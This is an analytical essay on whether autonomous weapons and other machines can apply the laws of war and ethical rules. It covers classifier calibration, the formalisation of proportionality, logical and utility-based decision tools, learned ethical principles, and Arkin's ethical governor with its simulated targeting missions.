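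Lawyers and philosophers also disagree about what a false positive counts as in law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons, describes a hypothetical enemy command centre where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. Proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a bomb that kills everyone inside, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The drone is likely to kill three to five civilians. The article argues that the attacker must choose the drone, because it kills fewer civilians and because the attacker is aiming at the command centre either way. The obvious objection is that the drone, unlike the bomb, singles out a cleaner and shoots at her. The article replies that only people carry out attacks, and that the drone merely executes a process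 that a person started.

The ICRC disagrees, holding that each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, this is an attack that must itself be lawful. Even if the article is right about this, its conclusion depends on the bomb being the only alternative. If the drone could send a picture to an operator who would recognise a mop, the duty to take feasible precautions would favour asking the operator. The setting also helps the drone, because most of the people in the building are soldiers, and it would do much worse in the street outside.

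### Confidence values that mislead

A threshold of 99 per cent protects civilians only if the classifier is well calibrated, which means that 90 per cent of the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 2 per cent of the people in the town were combatants, a program that gave every person a 2 per cent chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling combatants from civilians.

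*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 failure of an experimental US Air Force program. The program first received angled views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. A confidence threshold of 85 per cent would have given little protection, because the program was confident even when it was wrong.

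The researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator, calls this kind of failure brittleness. Armies are prone to it, according to the article, because they often can't collect the images they need. A car company can take more pictures of pedestrians, but armed forces can't easily photograph an enemy's missiles. They may also have huge amounts of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. Researchers increasingly generate artificial images to fill the gap. Recognition software has improved since 2021, but a good score on familiar images still doesn't establish that its confidence values will be reliable on unfamiliar ones.

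Calibration can also fail when the sensors and images are fine. Suppose engineers test the classifier from the table on images in which half the people are combatants. Its "combatant" labels are right 98 per cent of the time, so they calibrate it to report 98 per cent confidence. In the town with 200 combatants, those labels are right only 49 per cent of the time, but the classifier still reports 98 per cent confidence unless someone corrects for the lower proportion of combatants.

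One remedy is to have the machine ask a person whenever the risk of a mistake is above a set level. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, point out that this assumes the machine can estimate its risk of error more easily than it can identify the target. The Air Force program needed help most of the time but would seldom have asked for it.

### The truck and the grass-cutters

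In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare soldiers and machines in two situations that call for distinction. In the first, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces are operating. To spare it, the attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle and not, for example, a gun emplacement, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition.

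In the second, a group of women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to see that they are wearing ordinary clothes without military signs, that they are cutting grass rather than digging fighting positions, and that they are holding sickles rather than rifles.

The second scenario really happened in Afghanistan. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so American soldiers assumed they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns and inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. They killed one woman and wounded four other people, and the victims included children.

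Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually identify targets better than soldiers do. Soldiers identify targets less accurately when they have to do several things at once, and research suggests that gunners tend to assume an unknown vehicle is hostile because they expect to meet the enemy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces lost 35 tanks and fighting vehicles, 27 of them to their own fire. Trabucco and Heller repeat Arkin's points about fatigue and sensors, and cite a doorway security system that detects hidden weapons and identifies their type with nearly 95 per cent accuracy.

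The claim is most convincing for the sickles. A sharp image from a steady camera could well show whether an object is a curved blade or a rifle. The doorway system is weaker evidence, because people walk past it one at a time at close range, and nobody is shooting at it or hiding from it on a hillside. The truck's legal status depends on its cargo, which may be under a cover. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily be triggered by similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

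A classifier trained mostly on images of combatants has a bias towards identifying people as combatants built into its confidence values, as the example of the half-and-half test set shows. Trabucco and Heller are therefore too generous when they say that a machine will not take people for fighters merely because it expects to find the enemy. If all the women in the classifier's training images wore headscarves, it might also have taken the grass-cutters for men.

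They accept that existing systems struggle to recognise objects in crowded cities and that machines lag behind people in judgement. They don't claim to know whether machines or people would do better in either scenario, and call for research to find out. They also report that misidentification by people caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. This figure is closer than the Army's survey to the decision Arkin wants to improve. But it is a share of casualties, so working out how often soldiers misidentify people would also require the number of correct identifications.

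### Surrender, wounds and taking part

A camera can record a uniform, a rifle or a raised arm, but an autonomous machine has to infer from the recording whether someone is surrendering, too badly hurt to fight or taking a direct part in hostilities.

Surrender is the easiest of the three for a machine, because the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the duty to be clear falls on the person surrendering, so the attacker doesn't have to guess their intention. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise someone laying down a weapon and raising their hands, and some systems already have this ability. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed signal. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. It adds that a sensor could confuse the movements of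 a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises their hands with those of one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

The white flag need not be a serious obstacle, because a machine could hold fire whichever meaning was intended. It could also wait a moment longer than a frightened soldier to see where the rifle went, since it has no life of its own to protect. But Sparrow points out that enemy troops could exploit a machine that always held fire by signalling surrender whenever it approached and fighting again when it left. To prevent this, the machine would still have to judge intentions in order to tell real surrenders from false ones. If the machine can't take prisoners and no manned unit is nearby to collect the people who surrender, they may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, so their return wouldn't prove that the surrender was false.

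Sparrow sets out three standards for how reliable such recognition should be: a robot might have to do as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. People who care mainly about reducing deaths have reason to accept the first standard. The second is more plausible for anyone who thinks surrendering soldiers have a right to that effort, because an army owes them the same effort when it sends a robot.

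Whether an observer can tell that a soldier is badly wounded depends largely on where the observer is. Soldiers clearing a trench can hear screams and see that a man has lost his weapon, while a helicopter crew overhead may see only a shape. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges each observer by the information reasonably available to them, and that a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, similarly propose that each autonomous weapon may need its own standard for when an enemy is out of the fight.

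This is reasonable for a helicopter crew, but it could reward an army for buying cheap sensors, since the army would be responsible for less if its machines detected less. The duty to take feasible precautions limits this incentive. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that more precautions may count as feasible when no crew is at risk, so an unmanned submarine might have to use active sonar or even surface to identify a target. They also consider the reply that losing the submarine could endanger friendly forces who depend on it. The ICRC is concerned about scale, since a swarm that can't recognise the wounded might keep striking until there are no survivors, which could breach the ban on fighting on that basis.

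Direct participation is the hardest to recognise. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy but not if it is to sell them, and the theft could look the same on camera. A person on a balcony with a phone might be directing mortar fire or calling a relative. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends treating such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, and attacking only on visible signs such as someone aiming a weapon at friendly troops. That would protect most bystanders but miss many lookouts and spotters. It would not reliably protect the children with toy guns in Human Rights Watch's example.

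### Deception and unfamiliar conditions

In war, unlike in most uses of image recognition, an enemy tries to cause mistakes by manipulating what the sensors receive, so an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in combat. Fighters can cause false negatives by hiding rifles under coats or disguising a warship as a hospital ship. Hacking and false signals can cause both false positives and false negatives. Trabucco and Heller reply that weaker forces have fooled human soldiers in similar ways for centuries, and that only experiments can establish whether people detect such tricks better than machines do. Some evasions are lawful. For example, if a robot attacks only people who are firing, enemy troops can stop firing whenever it comes near, which Sparrow regards as entirely ethical.

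There is still little evidence from the field. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the New York Times's account of the strike. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, explains that the Russians sent the drone to the station and left the software on board to choose a target there. It selected propane tanks, which it had learned to identify. The drone missed them and hit a wall, and the explosion killed people sheltering nearby. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators could still read the recognition code in the wreckage.

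On these accounts, the software did not mistake a civilian for a combatant, and it may have recognised the tanks correctly before the drone missed. But identifying a propane tank doesn't establish whether the station was a military objective or whether anyone was sheltering beside it. The strike is evidence that armies already use this kind of recognition near civilians, though an error rate can't be estimated from a single case.

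Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons partly agree that the machines should be limited to targets that are hard to mistake. Trabucco and Heller suggest that a weapon that can't make finer distinctions should be confined to categories of target that can be attacked without question. The ICRC wants a treaty that restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and bans their use against people. Trabucco and Heller, by contrast, would let a machine attack soldiers if it could recognise them well enough.

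This remedy is best suited to the sea. Sparrow and Lucas note that there are fewer civilians there, and that sonar and radar distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras distinguish soldiers from civilians on land. They still identify four hard cases: a warship that belongs to a neutral country, one that is surrendering, one too badly damaged to fight or to signal, and a merchant ship that may be carrying enemy troops. A human crew could stop and search the merchant ship, but a robot probably could not.

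## Turning moral and legal principles into machine rules

A machine that identified every soldier and civilian correctly would still need rules for what to do next, and a program can apply a rule only after someone has defined each of its terms with a number or a test. Proportionality is a good example to try because it is one sentence long, commanders apply it every day, and critics of autonomous weapons often cite it as a rule that no machine could follow.

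### One sentence of law as a formula

The rule weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, turn this into a ratio. An attack passes if

*H* / *A* ≤ *p*

where *H* is the expected harm to civilians, *A* is the military advantage, and *p* is the point beyond which harm becomes excessive. A programmer could write that test in a minute. The work lies in supplying the three numbers.

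Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting where about twenty military, academic and government experts discussed what the terms mean. In one of their scenarios, the enemy has a command post in the middle of a crowded city. Bombing it would be disproportionate, but the attacker could cut off its electricity by destroying a power station on the outskirts. The station also supplies homes, hospitals and a water treatment plant.

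To calculate *H*, the programmer must decide what counts as harm. The experts agreed to count deaths in a hospital that loses power, but not stress or fear. They disagreed about post-traumatic stress disorder. Some thought that "injury" now covers serious mental injury, while others replied that the states that wrote the treaty never meant it to and that no commander could predict such injury. They also disagreed about illness. One expert thought that if an attack breaks a sewer that then floods a kindergarten, it would be absurd to count the broken pipe but not the sick children. Others would count only the risk of the children dying.

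The programmer must also decide how far into the future the program should count harm. A hospital that loses power may have generators and a week's fuel, and the attacker may not know whether more fuel will arrive. A few experts would count only short-term effects, and one would count only harm that is a single causal step from the attack. Others found no legal basis for these limits and would count any harm the commander can foresee, however late it comes. None of the experts wanted to count every effect. One described how sinking a ship in the Strait of Hormuz could raise the price of oil, force governments that import it to cut bread subsidies, and so increase deaths from malnutrition, but thought those deaths were too remote for a commander to consider.

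Military advantage is harder still to measure. A 1987 ICRC commentary limits it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces, but other definitions include anything that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Several states also measure the advantage of an attack as a whole. In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges and airfields around the Pas de Calais so that the Germans would expect the invasion there instead of in Normandy. Destroying any one bridge achieved little except as part of that deception, which achieved a great deal. Zając (2023) adds that one tank may hardly matter unless it is blocking the road that a commander has chosen for a major offensive. If the commander picks another road, the tank's value falls.

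Suppose the attack on the power station would kill 2 workers at once, 6 hospital patients over the next fortnight and 20 people who drink dirty water over the next six months. Suppose also that the advantage is worth 10 points if the programmer counts only the disruption to the command post, and 40 if the programmer counts the offensive that the disruption makes possible. The invented figures give these ratios:

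| Deaths counted | Advantage of 10 | Advantage of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers only (2) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Workers and patients (8) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All deaths over six months (28) | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The bombs, the building and the people who die are the same in all six cells, but the attack passes in three cells if *p* is 0.5 and in five if *p* is 1.

The treaty gives no value for *p*, and military practice helps only partly. Gisel's experts considered a strike that would kill Al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians. One expert felt there was no straight answer. Some armies use a matrix that grades harm and advantage as low, medium or high, and immediately treat high harm for a low advantage as excessive. Arkin's design for a governor also relies on a table. Many armies require a more senior officer to approve an attack if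 expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. In recent conflicts, that number has fallen from double to single figures, and sometimes to zero. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on targeting decisions, also draws on military practice for its thresholds of acceptable civilian harm.

A programmer should not copy an approval number into *p*, because an attack above the number may be lawful if the target is important enough, and one below it may be unlawful if the target is trivial. The numbers reflect policy, and coalitions have sometimes avoided them by giving a mission to a partner that did not use them.

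When the law provides no measure, programmers may invent one. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human operator and an AI adviser assessing proportionality together, and reduces the result to a score. In this model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the operator has delegated, which makes it negative in one run. The legal rule does not tie a target's value to how the operator and the adviser divide the work.

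Zając proposes splitting the judgement between people and machines. Estimating civilian harm from a blast is mostly physics, and armies already use software for it. People can assess the military advantage hours or days before the attack and decide how much harm would be excessive. For a conventional war of attrition, Zając suggests a "price tag", a maximum level of civilian harm that commanders assign to each type of enemy equipment. In the formula, the commander fixes *p* × *A* in advance and the machine only has to estimate *H*. This is probably the most practical way to encode the rule, because an officer makes the contestable judgement and can answer for it. Its weakness, as with the tank on the road, is that a limit set on Monday may be wrong by Wednesday, so the orders need an expiry date or someone who can revise them.

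Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, would let a system go further. Their design predicts the possible results of each attack, scores each result for military advantage and civilian welfare, and multiplies the scores by the probability of that result. The scores could come from a formula or from a program that learns from examples scored by people. Both methods put people's values into the machine, but averaging the scores of many annotators can hide their disagreements. The researchers accept that scoring is the main technical and moral difficulty, and that balancing the scores is easier.

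Formalising even a simple rule can change it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians least. Kwik and colleagues write this, for two targets, as an instruction to select the first if the advantages are similar and the first causes less harm, and otherwise to select the second. But the legal provision does not cover cases where the advantages are very different. A lawyer would notice this and stop, while a program following the instruction literally would select the second target.

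Their formula for minimising harm selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. If a small bomb would kill 2 civilians for an advantage of 10, and a large one would kill 6 for an advantage of 40, the formula selects the large bomb. Few people would call that minimising harm, though an attacker might defend the choice because the law lets commanders consider whether a precaution would sacrifice too much advantage.

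### Difficulties that other rules share

"Excessive" is vague, with clear cases on either side and no sharp line between them. Any fixed value of *p* creates a sharp line, so an attack might pass with 15 expected deaths and fail with 16, although no commander could explain what difference the sixteenth death made. A program can handle this better if it can also refer a case to a person, instead of only allowing or forbidding the attack. Armies already do this when they use their matrices to refer some combinations up the chain of command. The designers still have to decide where the range of cases to refer starts and ends, and what the machine does if nobody answers. Lawyers disagree about the default. The 1987 commentary favours civilians in cases of doubt, while Zając describes the present law as permitting the attack.

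Other rules use clear words but have exceptions that nobody can list in full. For example, a rule might say that a rescue boat must never move off while someone is holding on to its side. But the boat may need to move if burning fuel drifts towards it, or if the person holding on has a life jacket and someone without one is going under ten metres away. The programmer can add both exceptions, but the second needs its own exception for a person whose life jacket is leaking. Nallur points out that designers who fix the rules in advance can cover only the situations they anticipate. Developers of language models avoid part of the problem by writing principles in ordinary language and leaving the model to interpret them.

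Duties can also conflict. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, imagine a robot that helps a smoker at home. It has duties to protect the person's health and to respect their choices. They suggest that the robot should make sure the smoker knows the dangers and then not interfere. A robot that ranked health first would hide the cigarettes, while the opposite ranking would keep it silent. The sensible answer depends on what the smoker knows, so the robot has to ask before it can apply either duty.

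Some values have no common unit. Gisel's experts agreed that any commander would destroy thirty shops to spare ten civilians, but disagreed about whether property damage could ever outweigh a single life. Nearly all of them held that every civilian life counts the same under the law, although one suggested that a medic might count for more because medics save others. Zurek and colleagues ask whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. To make that choice, a program needs either a rule for how much art is worth a human life or a method that doesn't compare the two on one scale.

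### The cost of working out consequences

A machine with perfect values could still lack the time to apply them. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) uses a salad bar to introduce the problem. If ingredients taste different in combination, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second.

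Combinations of actions work the same way. With four possible actions there are 15 combinations, or 64 if the order matters, as it does when a crew must shut off the gas before it cuts through a wall. With twenty actions there are just over a million combinations and about 6.6 billion billion ordered plans. A computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 210 years. A faster computer would help little, because each extra action multiplies the number of ordered plans by more than the last one did.

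These figures apply only if the machine already knows what each plan would lead to. To predict this, it might use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. If the causes form a simple chain, the calculation is manageable. For networks in general it is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most experts believe there isn't one. Even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. Engineers can simplify the network, but Stenseke warns that the simplified version may not match reality. In the power station example, they might remove the link between the electricity supply and the water treatment plant, and the machine's prediction would then leave out most of the deaths.

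Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This matters less in a comparison with people, who can't evaluate 6.6 billion billion plans either. The results also concern finding the best possible answer in the worst case, whereas a rescue boat with three options needs only a good answer quickly. The results still give designers a reason to prefer prohibitions where they can, because checking a proposed action against twenty constraints takes only twenty checks if the machine knows the relevant facts. Proportionality takes more computation, because the machine has to predict the action's consequences before it can check the rule.

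### Four formal tools and one dilemma

In a variation on the rescue boat example, the boat can still reach either the adult, with a 90 per cent chance of survival, or the child, with a 50 per cent chance. A short cut through an area where divers are working would let it reach both swimmers with the same chances of survival, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of killing a diver. The rescue service forbids its boats to enter the area.

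Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed in the 1950s, is a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. If O*x* means that *x* is obligatory, then *x* is forbidden when O(not *x*) is true, and permitted when O(not *x*) is false. Designers can use this logic to write rules such as "it is forbidden to attack the hospital without a warning" and check whether a set of rules is consistent.

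Suppose the designer writes that the boat must rescue the adult, must rescue the child and must not enter the diving area. In the standard version of the logic, two obligations combine into an obligation to do both. The boat can do both only by entering the area, so entering is both obligatory and forbidden. A program using ordinary logic could derive any conclusion from this contradiction. Nallur reports that even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee how early governors written in formal logic would behave. The designer can repair the rules by requiring the boat to rescue at least one swimmer. The logic then permits going to either the adult or the child, but provides no basis for choosing between them.

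A machine can settle such conflicts by ranking its duties in order of importance, without measuring them in a common unit. Dennis and Fisher describe a system for unmanned aircraft, called ETHAN, that labels each plan with the principles it would violate and picks the plan whose violations rank as least serious. The boat's designer might rank protecting the divers first, rescuing children second and saving the most people third, in which case the boat would go to the child. The drawback is that in a strict ranking a lower duty never outweighs a higher one, however much is at stake, so the boat would still choose the child if the child had a 1 per cent chance of being saved.

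A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected total. If each survivor counts as 1 and each dead diver as −1, going to the adult scores 0.9, going to the child 0.5 and taking the short cut 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.3, so the boat takes the short cut. Utility functions can express degrees and probabilities, which the other two tools handle badly, but they require everything that matters, including human life, to be measured on one scale. They also don't settle how to treat risk. Stenseke notes that a machine could instead choose the action with the least bad worst outcome, which takes about the same computing time but can give a different answer. In the worst case the short cut kills a diver and saves nobody, so a boat that followed this rule would avoid it.

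The fourth tool combines prohibitions with a utility function. The machine should choose the action with the highest expected value among those that break no prohibition. If *L* is the set of permitted actions, it looks for the action *a* in *L* with the largest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *V*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine does *a*, and *V*(*o*) is the value of that outcome. The ban removes the short cut, and the boat goes to the adult because 0.9 is more than 0.5. Zurek and colleagues use the same structure for weapons, since their system removes every attack that fails a legal test and ranks the rest by military advantage.

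| Tool | What the designer supplied | Where the boat goes |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic logic | Rescue at least one swimmer; stay out of the diving area | To either swimmer |
| Ranked duties | Protect divers, then children first, then most survivors | To the child |
| Utility function | +1 for each survivor, −1 for each dead diver | Through the diving area |
| Optimisation under constraints | The same values, plus the ban | To the adult |

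Most of the differences come from what the designer supplied. If a child's life counted as two, the fourth method would send the boat to the child, by a score of 1.0 to 0.9. The choice of method also affects what a designer can express. The fourth is the most useful for most machines because it enforces some limits regardless of the arithmetic and still allows a choice among the remaining actions.

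A system of prohibitions fails if every available action breaks one of them. A weapon can then hold fire, as the system described by Zurek and colleagues would. A rescue boat has no such safe default, because people drown while it waits. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the same point about proposals to stop machines from acting wherever people disagree about ethics, noting that deciding not to act is also a moral choice.

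### Learning a principle from cases

People can often judge a case without being able to state the principle behind their judgement. Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* describes a program that works out principles through a dialogue with ethicists. It grew out of work on medical ethics, including the earlier program that advised nurses about patients who refused treatment.

The ethicists supply the cases, their ethically relevant features, and a verdict on which of two actions is better in each. Each action gets a score for each feature, such as preventing harm or respecting the patient's autonomy. The program subtracts one action's scores from the other's and looks for a general condition that fits all the verdicts. It does this with inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples.

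In a simplified example, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a misunderstanding. Compared with accepting the refusal, trying again to persuade the patient scores 4 points better on preventing harm and 1 point worse on autonomy, and the ethicists say the nurse should try again. A second patient, who understands the choice, refuses a vitamin pill. Here, trying again scores 1 point better on preventing harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the ethicists say the nurse should accept the refusal.

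Two principles fit both verdicts. Under one, the nurse tries again whenever this prevents serious harm. Under the other, the nurse tries again whenever this reduces the patient's autonomy only slightly. The principles conflict for a third patient, who fully understands the choice and refuses the life-saving antibiotic. The program can't infer the answer from the first two cases, so the ethicists have to judge this one, and their verdict rules out at least one of the principles.

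The method needs few cases if the problem is small. According to Anderson, Anderson and Armen, the medical program dealt with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. The method also makes decisions easier to check. Anderson and Anderson explain in *GENETH* that an inspector can trace each clause of a principle back to the cases it came from. In a later comparison, ethicists agreed with the program's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. Dennis and Fisher report that the program's developers later connected it to a simulated care robot, which chose between actions such as charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medicine and calling for help.

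The program's principles are consistent and complete only for the cases the ethicists gave it. If nobody included privacy as a feature, the program can't derive a rule about privacy from any number of cases about harm and autonomy. Somebody or something must also score each new situation, and a robot that wrongly scores a confused patient as fully informed will apply a good principle and reach a bad decision. A flooded town or a battlefield has far more than 18 combinations to cover.

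The method also relies on the ethicists agreeing. *GenEth*, a later article on the program, argues that agreement is likely in many areas where people will use such machines, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That is plausible for reminding people to take their medicine, but much less so for proportionality, since Gisel's experts disagreed about several of its basic terms.

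### Whose morality the machine should follow

If experts disagree, designers could ask the public. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues. Visitors saw an autonomous car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in nine ways, including number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from people in 233 countries and territories, and compared them to estimate how much each difference mattered.

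The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan and several Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and the Southern one consisted largely of Latin American countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. If designers followed these regional preferences, the rescue boat might go to the child in Mexico and to the adult in Japan.

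The respondents were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. The design also forced them to choose between groups. Bigman and Gray replied in 2020 that most people chose equal treatment for everyone when they had that option.

Even a perfect survey would face the objection that a popular choice isn't necessarily right. On average, the respondents preferred to spare people of higher social status, but it is hard to see why millions of responses would make it right to run over a homeless person instead of an executive. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already taken the opposite approach in 2017, when it ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents. Awad and colleagues did not claim that governments must follow the majority. Their results are more useful as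 a warning of which rules the public will resist, and as evidence that moral intuitions differ between countries.

Another response is to accept that nobody knows which moral theory is right and give each some weight. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version of this in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker assigns each theory a probability of being correct, multiplies that probability by the theory's rating of each action, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the action with the highest total, at least where the theories' ratings are comparable.

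Suppose the rescue service gives a 60 per cent probability to the view that all lives count equally and 40 per cent to the view that a child's life counts double. Going to the adult scores 0.9 on both views. Going to the child scores 0.5 on the first and 1.0 on the second, for a weighted total of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.7, so the boat goes to the adult. If the second view counted a child as five adults, the total for the child would be 1.3 and the boat would go to the child, even though the service was no more confident in that view. The method therefore needs a common scale for theories that may not share one, which is the same problem as with the museum and the hotel. A theory that treats some act as infinitely bad is a more serious problem, because it would determine the choice in every case involving that act even if the service gave the theory a probability of one in a million.

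Some philosophers would avoid this by treating the theories as parties in a parliament, which bargain or vote and hold seats in proportion to each theory's probability. Nallur describes a simpler possibility in the HERA project, where a program checks which of several ethical principles, written as logical formulas, permit an action. The rescue service could allow only actions that every principle permits, but the more principles it added, the more often the boat would have no permitted way to reach anyone.

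## Checking an action before it is carried out

A machine usually uses two programs to apply the constraints its programmers have written. A controller proposes the next action, and an ethical governor checks it against the constraints before the motors or weapons carry it out. Arkin built the best-known governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in 2009, at the end of his US Army project. It is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running at a safe speed.

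Formally, let *U* be the set of all uses of lethal force that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Every action *r* that the robot carries out must satisfy

*r* ∉ *U*

If the controller proposes an action in *U*, the governor blocks it or substitutes an acceptable alternative. Nobody can list everything in *U* beforehand, so the governor has to test each proposal as it arrives.

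### From proposal to permission

The check starts when the controller proposes to attack a target. An evidence program turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is identified", "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a medical facility". An identification counts only if its confidence value is above the threshold for that mission. The program rewrites all these statements each time the controller proposes an attack.

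The governor then retrieves the active constraints. Each is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a plain-language description and a logical condition. The constraint that protects cultural property, for example, has the condition "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory for every mission, while those from a particular mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

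Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the rest of the procedure as pseudocode. In plainer words, it runs like this:

```
WHILE force is authorised, military necessity exists
      and a person has accepted responsibility:
   IF the target is identified with enough certainty:
      IF no prohibition applies:
         IF at least one obligation applies:
            search for a proportionate way to attack
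            IF the search succeeds: attack
            ELSE: hold fire and continue the mission
         ELSE: hold fire and continue the mission
      ELSE IF the target has surrendered or is wounded:
         treat it as a non-combatant
         tell friendly forces to take a prisoner
      ELSE: hold fire, report the reason and replan
   report status
```

An earlier version of the pseudocode went straight from the search to the attack. The developers said in their explanation that a failed search would block the attack, but they had left out the line of code that would block it.

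The robot may use force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The second condition is stricter than the law of war. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission is not enough and that the mission's orders must state which targets the robot has to attack, partly so that the people who gave the orders can be identified as responsible. A robot that meets a lawful target its orders do not mention holds fire. If the orders do mention the target, the robot attacks whenever the other checks pass, without the restraint that Shany and Shereshevsky value in soldiers, unless someone has written that restraint into the orders.

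The proportionality search begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries each position from which the aircraft could release it. It rejects positions from which an attack would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage an attack from each of the others would cause, and keeps the least harmful. If even that attack would cause too much harm relative to the target's importance, the search tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

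Arkin and his co-authors present this search as an application of Walzer's double intention, since its purpose is to reduce civilian harm. But the search is less thorough than it could be, because it stops at the first weapon that passes and never checks whether a weaker one would have destroyed the target without hurting anyone. An attacker who has to choose means that reduce civilian harm should at least make that comparison.

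### A cemetery and a convoy

The developers tested the governor in simulated missions in which an unmanned aircraft patrolled a route with two areas where it was allowed to attack. They set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an unlawful strike.

In one mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a permitted area. The evidence program reports that the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is in the permitted area and is near a cultural landmark. The developers classed the cemetery as a landmark, which triggers the prohibition on attacking near one, so the governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations or running the search. It reports which constraint was responsible, so that the commander knows why the attack was blocked and the planning software can look for an alternative.

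The case re-enacts a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulation matches a decision people had already made correctly, so it doesn't show a machine preventing a human mistake.

In the other mission, the aircraft identifies a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and an obligation applies because the orders require the aircraft to attack enemy convoys. The program starts its search and rejects every release position that would damage the hospital, since a prohibition covers that. For the flats and the taxi, it uses a table of how much collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) is acceptable at each level of military necessity, meaning the importance of the target to the mission:

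| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The developers set the necessity at 2, which allows low collateral damage but not medium. That excludes any position that would damage the flats. The program then finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It counts this as low collateral damage, so the attack goes ahead.

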